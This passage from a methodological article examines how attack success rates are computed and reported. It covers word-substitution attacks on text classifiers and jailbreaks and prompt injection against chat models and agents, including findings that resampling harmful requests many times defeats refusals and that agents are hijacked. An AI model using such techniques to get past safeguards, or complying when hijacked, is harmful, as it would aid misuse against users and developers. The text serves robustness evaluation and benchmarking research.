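The new defence does better in the other three combinations of model and dataset, provided that both methods use the stated definition. For a convolutional network that sorts questions by topic, the new defence has higher after-attack accuracy under PWWS than GBM (56.1% compared with 48.2%) but lower clean accuracy (63.3% compared with 72.8%). At these accuracies, it gives more correct labels than GBM only if attackers alter more than about 55% of the questions.

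### Ranking one set of defences four ways

Wang and Lin report clean accuracy, after-attack accuracy, success rate and query counts for their nine models. The table shows TextFooler's results against RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on multiple-choice commonsense questions. The brackets give each model's rank, with more queries counted as better. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT train on altered word vectors, and the other defences mainly discourage overconfident predictions.

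| Defence | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.87% (4) | 48.24% (6) | 19.43% (6) | 11.94 (6) |
| PGD | 59.11% (6) | 48.01% (7) | 18.77% (4) | 11.92 (7) |
| FreeLB | 60.77% (2) | 48.73% (3) | 19.81% (7) | 11.99 (5) |
| TAVAT | 60.81% (1) | 48.51% (4) | 20.22% (9) | 12.01 (4) |
| Flooding-X | 58.64% (8) | 47.42% (8) | 19.13% (5) | 11.91 (8) |
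| Label smoothing | 59.46% (5) | 48.48% (5) | 18.46% (3) | 12.04 (joint 2) |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 58.39% (9) | 46.76% (9) | 19.92% (8) | 12.04 (joint 2) |
| TTSO | 59.91% (3) | 49.12% (2) | 18.01% (2) | 11.62 (9) |
| TTSO++ | 58.94% (7) | 50.89% (1) | 13.65% (1) | 12.88 (1) |

TTSO++, Wang and Lin's own method, ranks first on all three measures of robustness but seventh on clean accuracy. TAVAT has the highest clean accuracy and ranks fourth on after-attack accuracy, but it also has the highest attack success rate of all nine. TAVAT would therefore count as slightly better than no defence by after-attack accuracy and slightly worse by attack success rate.

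Most of these ranks mean little because the differences between models are so small. The models ranked third to seventh by after-attack accuracy are within 0.72 points of each other, or about nine of the dataset's 1,221 questions. The query counts are even closer, and the eight models below TTSO++ differ by less than half a query. TTSO ranks second by success rate but last by queries, perhaps because the counts cover only successful attacks and so exclude any that used many queries before TTSO stopped them.

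On a second set of common-sense questions, recomputing the success rate changes which model has the lower one. Wang and Lin report 11.36% for TTSO++ and 12.44% for TAVAT. But they also report that the accuracy of TTSO++ falls from 72.22% to 63.01% under attack, which gives a success rate of 12.75%, slightly higher than TAVAT's. At least one of the three printed figures for TTSO++ must be wrong. If the after-attack accuracy should be 64.02%, the printed success rate is right and TTSO++ still has the lower rate.

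The choice of measure matters much less when a defence has a large effect. On a paraphrase recognition task with BGE-M3, a newer model, TTSO++ raised after-attack accuracy under TextFooler from 4.8% to 44.6% and lowered the success rate from 94.5% to 47.8%. The average successful attack took 385 queries instead of 152, and clean accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. Wang and Lin's use of TextFooler's default settings is a larger concern here. TTSO++ changes the model's confidence, which TextFooler uses to choose replacements, so an attack adapted to the defence might remove some of the 40-point gain in after-attack accuracy.

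## Chat models and the number of attempts

A chat model writes free text instead of choosing a label, and its developers train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an attack that tries to make the model comply anyway, for example by rewording the request, translating it or setting it in a story. A prompt injection hides an instruction in material that the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker, such as an email it is summarising.

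A classifier normally gives the same text the same label every time. A chat model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and higher values give unlikely words a better chance. A chat model's output also has no correct label to be compared with, so a judge has to decide whether each response counts as a success.

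The denominator also changes. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that for jailbreaks, "attack success rate" normally means the share of goals met, although the name suggests the share of attacks that worked. A goal is something the attacker wants from the model, such as an answer to a particular request. If an attacker makes 50 attempts at each of 100 goals and meets 60 of the goals at least once, the usual figure would be 60%, even if only 80 of the 5,000 attempts (1.6%) succeeded.

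### The one-attempt rate and the any-of-k rate

The one-attempt rate is the share of goals met on a single attempt, and the any-of-k rate is the share met at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the earlier formula for m candidate texts applies, with k in place of m:

chance of meeting the goal within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

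The any-of-k rate is the average of this chance over all the goals. It depends on how p is spread across them, as these two invented sets of goals show:

| Goals | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal has p = 0.2 | 20% | 89% |
| Half have p = 0.4, half have p = 0 | 20% | 50% |

In the second set, the rate cannot exceed 50%, however many attempts are made. For a given one-attempt rate, the any-of-k rate is highest when every goal has the same p, because each equal increase in p adds less than the one before. Over ten attempts, raising p from 0 to 0.2 adds 89 percentage points to the chance of meeting a goal, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 adds only 10. A one-attempt rate of 20% is therefore compatible with a ten-attempt rate anywhere from 20% to 89%. The rate would be 20% if a fifth of the goals were always met and the rest never were, and 89% if every goal had a p of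 0.2.

The spread matters less to an attacker who will accept success on any goal. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes repeated attempts at one goal from attempts that each pick a new goal at random. In the second case, the chance of at least one success depends only on the average p and the number of attempts, so ten attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success in both sets above.

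Many real goals have a very small p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with k, as the formula predicts. But for most of the models, the average over all requests improved much more slowly, roughly as a power of k, because attempts soon succeeded on the easy requests and only the hard ones remained.

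If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of goals still unmet after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. If every goal instead had p = 0.5, the average success rate on one attempt would be the same, but only 0.1% of goals would remain unmet after ten. Progress is slower if more goals have a p near zero. If p follows a Beta distribution, the unmet share eventually falls in proportion to k^(−α), where a smaller α means more very hard goals. With α = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the unmet share. Llama 3 8B, a small model, did not follow this power law, because the attack met every goal within its budget and no group of very hard goals slowed the average.

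This makes extrapolating from a short test risky. If a goal has p = 0.001, 100 attempts will all fail about 90% of the time. The goal then looks the same as one that can never be met, but 5,000 attempts would almost certainly meet it. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the observed successes and use it to predict the rate at larger k. On synthetic data, their method estimated the rate of improvement with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the average curve. The prediction still depends on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero, where the data are least informative.

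### Comparing many attempts with one

In a 2023 comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, an attack called Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 0.89 against Llama 2 13B Chat, and an older attack, GCG, had a success rate of 0.31. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks words. It collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. The judge then assessed only the response that a scoring model rated most promising. GCG ran 500 steps to optimise a string of characters to add to the request, and then collected one response.

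The two rates therefore measure different things. If every request had the same p, a p of about 0.6% would be enough to reach 89% in 392 attempts, far below GCG's 31% on a single response. But GCG used 500 steps of optimisation to prepare that response, so the comparison doesn't show that GCG is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count GCG as successful on a request if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps succeeded.

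They also tested whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable, by drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. On the 13B model, the one-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, p fell for many requests but rose slightly above zero for others that had almost never succeeded. This is much like moving from the second invented set of goals to the first, which raises the any-of-ten rate from 50% to 89% without changing the one-attempt rate.

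A third test measured how much elaborate jailbreaks add to simple repetition. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreaks, counting a success if any of about 50 attempts worked, but gave the unmodified requests only one attempt each. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88% on that model, and many of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is only approximate, but a jailbreak that succeeds at least once in 50 attempts on 60% of requests may well be less effective than sending the unmodified requests 50 times.

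The 83% may be too high. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to the 7B model 100 times each, at the more ordinary temperature of 0.8. The share of goals met was 100% according to a check for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. One author read the answers informally and put the share at about 42%. The classifier comes from the same 2023 study as the judge behind the 83%, so the 83% probably also includes responses that a person would reject. Incoherent text is also more likely at a temperature of 2.0.

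A judge's false positives accumulate over repeated attempts. If it marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in 100 failed attempts is 63%. A judge that looks accurate on single responses can therefore be useless for measuring how often at least one of 100 attempts succeeds.

Even so, repetition clearly matters in this experiment. With one response per request, the same model met none of the 50 goals under any of the three judges. That fits a very small p, since an any-of-100 rate of 50% requires a p of only 0.7% if p is the same for every goal.

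The number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that sets the request in layers of fiction and another that repeatedly rewrites it, both against the model Vicuna 7B:

| Attempts allowed | Fiction | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 1 for fiction, up to 25 for rewriting | 32% | 64% |
| Revised: up to 5 for each | 66% | 16% |

The fiction attack gained 34 points from four more attempts. If every goal had the same 0.32 chance of success per attempt, five attempts would have reached 85%, so the chances probably varied between goals. The fall in the rewriting attack's rate is harder to interpret. The attack originally ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and the revised version ran only one, so it had fewer starting points as well as fewer attempts.

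Papers sometimes use the same name for different rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found "Top-1" used both for the share of goals met by at least one template and for the share met by the best single template. If an attacker has three templates and each meets a different 30 of 100 goals, with no overlap, the first rate is 90% and the second is 30%.

### Adjusting for the baseline

In the study by Chu and colleagues, the first-attempt success rate of unmodified requests ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B. In some categories it was above 80%. Part of the reason is that some of the requests were harmless. Several in the adult content category, for instance, asked for ordinary information about dating apps or how websites charge their customers. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy they were supposed to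 violate, and found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Answering an allowed request isn't a failure by the model, even if the judge counts it as a successful attack.

One way to allow for a high baseline is to calculate how much of the remaining room the attack uses. If A is the success rate with the attack and B is the rate without it,

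baseline-adjusted rate = (A − B)/(1 − B).

Suppose the attack meets every goal that the unmodified request meets, and also a share a of the others. Then A = B + (1 − B)a, and solving for a gives the formula a = (A − B)/(1 − B). Harmless requests that the model answers with or without the attack don't count toward a.

The adjustment works only if the baseline had the same number of attempts as the attack. For the best jailbreak on Llama 2 7B Chat, A is 0.88. The adjusted rate is 0.83 with the one-attempt baseline of 0.31, but only 0.29 (0.05/0.17) with the any-of-50 baseline of 0.83. The 0.29 isn't a reliable estimate because it mixes results from two judges, but it shows how much of an apparent advantage can come from repetition. It is also very imprecise, because the published margin of four points either way on A becomes 24 points when divided by 0.17, before counting any error in the baseline.

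An attack can also fail on goals that the plain request meets, perhaps because its strange wording prompts a refusal. Suppose the plain request meets 31 of 100 goals and the attack meets 60, but only 20 goals are met by both. The attack then met 40 of the 69 goals that the plain request missed, or 58%, while the formula gives 29/69, or 42%. Researchers who have the outcome for each goal can count directly how many of the missed goals the attack met.

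The adjusted rate can be misleading when comparing the safety of two models, even if all the counts are right. Suppose one model answers 50% of truly harmful requests without an attack and 60% with one, and another answers none without an attack and 30% with one. The adjusted rates are 20% and 30%, so the second model looks worse, although it is safer in both conditions. The formula removes harmful requests that a model wrongly answers without an attack along with the harmless ones, so removing the harmless requests from the test set first is better.

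### What developers and institutes report

Some of the clearest figures for repeated attempts come from tests of prompt injection against agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2025) reports an average success rate of 57% over five malicious tasks. Trying each attack 25 times raised the average to 80%.

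The table compares this with figures for later models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates for Opus 4.5. VentureBeat gives the rates for Opus 4.6 operating a computer's graphical interface, taken from the model's system card, the developer's report on tests of the model. The last three rows come from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The final column shows what the any-of-k rate would be if every goal had the same p.

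| Target model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If p were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% in 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

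Every measured rate is below the one in the final column, as expected if some goals are much harder than others. For Opus 4.5, assuming that p is the same for every goal predicts the rate after ten attempts fairly well but gives a rate that is far too high after 100, by which time most of the remaining goals are probably hard.

The tests differ, so only the last three rows are comparable. Those rows come from 1,130 attacks that had already worked well across several models, so even the one-attempt rates don't show how often a typical attack succeeds. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other developers' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. The gap between models also depends on k. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is about 15 times Opus 5's after one attempt and ten times after 15 attempts.

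The number of goals limits the precision of some of these figures. After 200 attempts, the rate for Opus 4.6 was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which matches 11 and 8 goals out of 14. If the test had only 14 goals, the 95% interval around 78.6% runs from about 52% to 92%, and more attempts at the same goals would not narrow it much.

For coding agents, the Opus 5 card gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios broken at least once. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. These are the results with the models' extended reasoning turned on, with and without "probes", which check incoming material for hidden instructions:

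| Target model | Attempts | Scenarios | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

An attempt rate of 0.56% sounds negligible, but it is about 45 successes, and they broke almost a third of the scenarios. The probes cut successful attempts by about 70% for all three models. The number of scenarios broken fell by 69% for Opus 5, but by only 35% for Opus 4.8 and 29% for Sonnet 5. A defence that stops most attempts may still let one through in 200. (The counts are small, and Sonnet 5's improvement is only two scenarios.)

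The attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models, so this was a transferred attack. An attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might do better, and the gain can be large. In CAISI's work, new attacks developed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the success rate against it from 11% to 81% on tasks not used to develop them, a much bigger gain than from repeating an attack 25 times.

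An attempt rate without scenario counts is weak evidence of how many goals an attacker can meet. On its page about prompt-injection defences, Anthropic describes a browser test that made 100 attempts per environment and measured success as a percentage of attacks. A rate of 1% could mean that all 100 attempts worked in 1% of the environments and none worked in the rest, or that one attempt in 100 worked in every environment.

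Many developers publish less than this. A VentureBeat comparison from spring 2026 lists rates at several attempt counts for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, a single score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and no multi-attempt results from Google or Meta.

### How far the parallel with candidate sets goes

An attacker who tries 50 synonyms or asks 50 times is more likely to succeed than one who tries once, even though the target model is no weaker. In both cases, the measured success rate is usually lower than it would be if every try had an equal, independent chance of success.

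An attack on a classifier has to try new texts, and the later ones are often further from the original in meaning. An attack on a chat model can instead succeed by repeating one text, so its any-of-k rate can rise even when the search space contains only the original request. Repetition doesn't change the request's meaning, although the model's answers may be incoherent.

Exhaustive search also shows whether a classifier's search space contains a successful text. Repeated sampling can't rule out success, because a model that refuses 100 times may still answer on the 101st attempt. If p is above zero for every goal, the any-of-k rate approaches 100% as k grows. That limit is the same for robust and weak models, but the rate at a realistic k can distinguish them.

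Drawing more independent samples can't make an attack less successful, because the attacker still has the first k responses. Greedy search has no such guarantee, since extra candidates can lead it down a worse path, as the earlier example showed. The guarantee also fails if the attacker divides a fixed budget differently, as in the rewriting experiment, where each revision depended on earlier results.

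Real attackers can't always use a large k. The Opus 5 card notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely, and someone who plants an instruction in a web page may never learn whether it worked. An attacker targeting a classifier can usually stop as soon as the label changes, but someone who collects 392 responses from a chat model still has to work out which of them, if any, is a useful answer.

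## What to report so that results can be compared

Jin and colleagues released TextFooler's code, target models and test texts with their paper, but researchers still disagree about the attack's settings because the paper and the code don't match.

### One attack, several settings

The TextFooler paper gives the attack's minimum similarity between words as 0.7, while Morris and colleagues give 0.5. According to a comment in TextAttack's version of the attack, the released code and some tests indicate that the value is 0.5.

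The published success rates therefore probably come from the looser threshold. Anyone who rebuilt TextFooler from the paper alone would use 0.7, which leaves the attack fewer candidates than it had in the original experiments. A new attack tested beside it at 0.5 would have an unfair advantage. Enhos and colleagues list 0.5 for TextFooler and say their baselines follow the original papers, although the TextFooler paper gives 0.7.

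The threshold for sentences is harder to recover. Jin and colleagues give it a symbol, ε, but no value. According to TextAttack's comments, the code uses 0.5 and calculates similarity from θ, the angle between the two sentence vectors. The usual formula is 1 − θ/π, with θ in radians, but the code leaves out the division by π. Its rule is therefore

1 − θ ≥ 0.5,

which allows angles of up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The same limit is 0.841 in the usual formula and 0.878 as a cosine similarity. Someone who read "0.5" and applied the usual formula would allow angles of up to 90 degrees, and the filter would remove almost nothing.

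TextAttack's version also has rules that the paper doesn't mention. It lets nouns and verbs replace each other, and it compares 15-word windows instead of whole texts. It skips the sentence check for texts shorter than 15 words. Sentences in SNLI average eight words, so most of them would never be checked. That may be why removing the check raised the success rate on SNLI by only half a point. It would also help explain why the original and altered SNLI texts have an average similarity of only 0.45, which is below the threshold on all three scales.

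### One attack, two success rates

Morris and colleagues report two success rates for TextFooler against BERT on short film reviews, 86.6% and 91.1%, which are also hard to reconcile. The 86.6% and the rates in the same row for long film reviews and Yelp probably come from Jin and colleagues' run. The rates for SNLI and MultiNLI don't match that run, so the row probably combines two sets of experiments. The run that gave 91.1% used TextAttack and averaged 77 queries per review, while Jin and colleagues reported 166.

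A gap of 4.5 points is too large to be explained by the choice of reviews (p < 0.01). The two runs may have used differently trained copies of BERT, different software or different thresholds, but the published details are not enough to tell which.

Genetic search reached 95.0% under TextFooler's constraints, 3.9 points above the 91.1% from the same software. A reader who took the 86.6% from the wrong table as the baseline would calculate a lead of 8.4 points, more than twice as large.

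### A minimum report

The last column of this table shows which published recommendations support each field. A dash means that the field doesn't come from Morris and colleagues, Yoo and colleagues or Chouldechova and colleagues, and that the support for it comes from the calculations and experiments in earlier sections.

| Field | What to give | Reason | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | Inputs skipped, successes and failures | They give every version of the rate and its margin of error | — |
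| Accuracy | Clean and after-attack accuracy on the attacked inputs | Checks the counts and helps to compare models | — |
| Inputs | Dataset and sampling method | Rates vary with length and subject | Chouldechova and colleagues |
| Target model | Exact version or released weights, and output settings for a chat model | Two copies trained separately can differ | Chouldechova and colleagues |
| Access | Class probabilities or labels only | Probabilities can guide the search | Chouldechova and colleagues |
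| Candidates | Source and maximum number per word, N | A larger set usually raises the rate | Morris and colleagues, Yoo and colleagues |
| Constraints | Every rule, with its measure, its threshold and the texts it compares | Constraints can change the rate by 80 points | Morris and colleagues, Yoo and colleagues |
| Search method | All settings and the number of seeds | Random searches vary between runs | — |
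| Queries | Budget, which queries count, and which inputs the average covers | The leading attack can change with the budget | Yoo and colleagues |
| Validity | Question asked, judge, sample size and share valid | Some successes change the correct label | Morris and colleagues |

The counts matter most because readers can calculate many other measures from them. Morris and colleagues report 7,382 successful attacks from 9,595 training reviews, but not how many of those reviews BERT had already misclassified. The success rate was therefore at least 76.9%, but readers can't calculate the exact rate from the paper.

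TextAttack's introductory page is a good example of how to report the counts, but it gives an average of 32.7 queries for "the 157 successful attacks". Only 128 of the 157 attempts succeeded, so a reader can't tell whether the average includes the failures.

Official guidance offers little help here, since the formula in the OECD catalogue is as vague about the denominator as many papers are.

### What to add where possible

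The fields below take more work or computation to report. They matter most for a paper that claims a better search method or a more robust model.

| Field | What it adds | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates left after filtering, word by word | The real size of the search space, since N is only an upper limit | — |
| Success at several query budgets | Which attack leads at each budget | Yoo and colleagues |
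| Success with nested candidate sets, such as the nearest 10, 25 and 50 words | How much of the rate depends on the number of candidates | — |
| The new search method in an older attack's space | The effect of the search method alone | Morris and colleagues, Yoo and colleagues |
| The judge's error rates for each model and attack | A way to correct the success rate | Chouldechova and colleagues |
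| Spread of results over seeds | How much luck affects one run | — |
| Results for each correct label | Whether the attack works in only one direction | — |
| A log with each input's original text, final text, outcome and query count | Paired tests, and almost any rate that a later reader needs | Chouldechova and colleagues |

Reporting success rates by label matters because changing a model's prediction in one direction can be much easier than in the other. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the model call a real news article fake, but much harder to make it call a fake one real. Suppose an attack succeeds on 95% of real articles and 65% of fake ones. Its overall success rate is 80% if half the articles are real, but 89% if four-fifths are.

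### What the published recommendations ask for

Morris and colleagues ask researchers to keep new search methods separate from new constraints, so readers can see which one raised the success rate. They also recommend their own method for setting similarity thresholds from human ratings of meaning. For future surveys, they suggest mixing in a few easy items with known answers and rejecting the work of people who get them wrong.

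Two sets of TextFooler ratings support their warning about how the question is worded. When Jin and colleagues asked whether TextFooler's film reviews were similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the originals, the average was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Morris and colleagues asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, the average was 3.37 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to "not sure". The reviews came from attacks on different models, but the different questions probably explain much of the difference in ratings.

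Yoo and colleagues say that researchers who claim a new search method beats an older one must run the new method in the older one's search space. They also want researchers to account for the number of queries, which earlier comparisons often left out.

Chouldechova and colleagues, writing mainly about chat models, ask researchers to state what counts as success, which population of goals the test represents, and what resources and information the attacker has. They liken a mismatch in these definitions to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another, a comparison that a larger sample wouldn't make fair.

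They also want researchers to check that the goals are harmful. For a classifier, the equivalent is checking that the test texts are labeled correctly.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. Readers usually can't correct this unless the logs are very detailed. The existing logs weren't, so the group had to run new experiments for its case study.

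### Filling in the form for two papers

This table fills in the form for TextFooler and *LBA*, the 2026 hard-label attack, both against BERT on short film reviews. "Not stated" means the paper's main text doesn't give the information.

| Field | TextFooler | *LBA* |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped, succeeded, failed | 140, 745, 115, calculated from the accuracies | 18, 437, 45 with 50 queries, inferred from the decimals |
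| Clean and after-attack accuracy | 86.0% and 11.5% | Not stated; 96.4% and 9.0% from the inferred counts |
| Inputs | 1,000 at random from the test set, released | 500 at random from the test set |
| Target model | BERT base, weights released | BERT from TextAttack, exact version not stated |
| Access | Probabilities | Labels only |
| Candidates | Up to 50 neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding | Synonyms; source and number not stated |
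| Word threshold | 0.7 in the paper, 0.5 in the code | Not stated |
| Sentence threshold | Not stated; 0.5 in the code, without dividing by π | None stated; similarity is part of a quality score |
| Candidates left after filtering | Not stated | Not stated |
| Search and seeds | Greedy, so no seeds needed | Random sampling; seeds not stated |
| Query budget | None stated; average of 166 queries | 50, 100 and 150, including the search for a first success |
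| Success at several budgets | Not stated | 90.7%, 93.6% and 94.6% |
| Nested candidate sets | Not tested | Not stated |
| Validity | People checked attacks on an LSTM, not on BERT | Label kept in 66.2% according to GPT-4o and 70.4% according to people |
| Judge's error rates | Not stated | Only GPT-4o's accuracy on original texts, 91.5% |

In TextFooler's human check, two judges labelled a mixture of original and altered reviews, and their labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time. This figure can't be used to correct TextFooler's success rate against BERT, because the altered reviews came from the attack on the LSTM, and the attack may make different replacements against a different target model.

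The two validity figures for *LBA* aren't directly comparable either, because GPT-4o judged texts made with 50 queries and ten volunteers judged texts made with 100. The volunteers all saw the same 50 altered reviews, so the margin of error for the 70.4% is about 13 points either way, and adding more raters wouldn't reduce it.

The inferred counts come from the paper's two-decimal success rates. The table of attacks on BERT has nine different rates for short film reviews, covering the hard-label attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger. The only denominator up to 500 that fits all nine is 482. For example, 437/482 is 90.66%. If the attacks skipped misclassified texts, BERT got 482 of the 500 reviews right, or 96.4%, about ten points higher than in Jin and colleagues' work. One possible reason is that this collection of reviews has no official test set, so a model that someone else trained may have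 seen some of the test reviews.

For long film reviews, the same method gives a denominator of 268, the only one that fits the rates. If the attacks had run on the stated 500 reviews, BERT's clean accuracy would be 53.6%, barely better than guessing between two labels. BERT usually gets about 90% of these reviews right, so the attacks probably ran on about 300. Reporting the number of reviews sampled, the number BERT classified correctly, and the number of successful attacks would have settled the question.

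The form would also help to catch two other questionable details in *LBA*. The paper names one target chat model as "GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20", but "tts" normally stands for text-to-speech, so this may not be the model that classified the reviews. The paper also says that a test of the attack's components used the 100-query budget, but the figures for the full attack are identical to its 50-query results in the main table.

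### Objections to a common standard

Testing every search method in every space takes a lot of computation. The benchmark by Yoo and colleagues covers ten search methods, three search spaces and five model-dataset pairs, or 150 combinations. Judging from their averages, particle swarm used about 150 million queries on its successful Yelp attacks alone, compared with less than a million for ranking by masking.

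Most papers don't need a full grid. The minimum report needs no further attacks on the target, because the researchers already have these details or can save them during the run, although checking validity takes people's time. One extra run in the older attack's search space is often enough to support a claim about a new search method. A single long run usually gives the success rate at every smaller budget. Nested candidate sets need separate runs, but a random sample of 200 inputs would be enough to detect large effects. The margin of error for each rate would be at most seven percentage points, which is too wide to separate two similar attacks but would still reveal an 80-point effect.

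Another objection is that no single search space suits every attacker. Morris and colleagues say their own constraints won't be the best choice in every situation. For example, someone submitting a plagiarised essay needs correct grammar, but someone sharing an illegal copy of a document may not mind noticeable changes, because the readers know about them and want the document anyway.

A common reporting form can still work for both attackers, because it requires researchers to describe their search space but doesn't dictate which space to use. To compare their results with other papers, they could also run the attack in two published spaces, one strict and one loose. The strict space alone wouldn't be enough, because search methods give similar results when there are few candidates to choose from.

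Some projects don't need a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many tests of AI systems aim only to find examples of bad behaviour. One confirmed example shows that a failure can happen, however many attempts it took to find.

Fixed benchmarks also encourage researchers to tune their attacks to the test. If someone tries 20 equally good settings on 860 reviews and reports the best result, the reported success rate will be about two percentage points too high on average, assuming the results vary independently. The bias is smaller, but still present, when every setting runs on the same reviews.

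Practicing an attack on the test set can cause a similar problem. Enhos and colleagues ran up to 2,000 practice attacks on test reviews before evaluating their attack on 1,000 reviews from the same set. If they drew both samples independently from the standard 25,000 test reviews, up to about 80 of the evaluated reviews would also have been used for practice.

The best protection against tuning an attack to the test texts is to choose its settings on separate texts, then draw a new sample for the final test and release the list of inputs. An attack can still be tuned to that kind of text if the new sample comes from the same dataset, so a result on a second dataset is also useful. The reporting form doesn't add to the problem, because it standardises how a test is described and researchers can still change the texts.

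### How to compare two papers

A reader with two published success rates can take these steps:

1. Convert both results to counts, then calculate the standard success rate and its margin of error. If a paper doesn't give enough information to identify the denominator, don't compare its rate with others.
2. Match the inputs, target model, access, candidates, constraints, query budget and definition of success. If both papers ran the same baseline attack, compare its results too. A large difference suggests that the experiments don't match, even if the descriptions do.
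3. Decline to compare the attacks if an important difference remains and neither paper has a run that accounts for it.

The first step gives 86.6% for TextFooler and 90.7% for *LBA*. The second step shows that the attacks had different access and query budgets and probably targeted different copies of BERT, so the four-point gap is not evidence that either attack is better.

*LBA* provides a closer comparison because it ran TextFooler itself. With 150 queries, TextFooler succeeded on 73.2% of the reviews and the new attack on 94.6%. Both attacks had the same target model and query budget, and TextFooler had the advantage of seeing the probabilities. But the main text doesn't say whether the two attacks had the same candidates and constraints, so we can't attribute the gap to the search method.

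Two attacks can sometimes be compared even when their conditions differ. Suppose they run on the same inputs and the same model, and one has a clearly higher success rate despite a smaller budget, less access and a search space that lies entirely inside the other's. Every difference in conditions favours the attack with the lower rate, so the higher rate must come from a better search.
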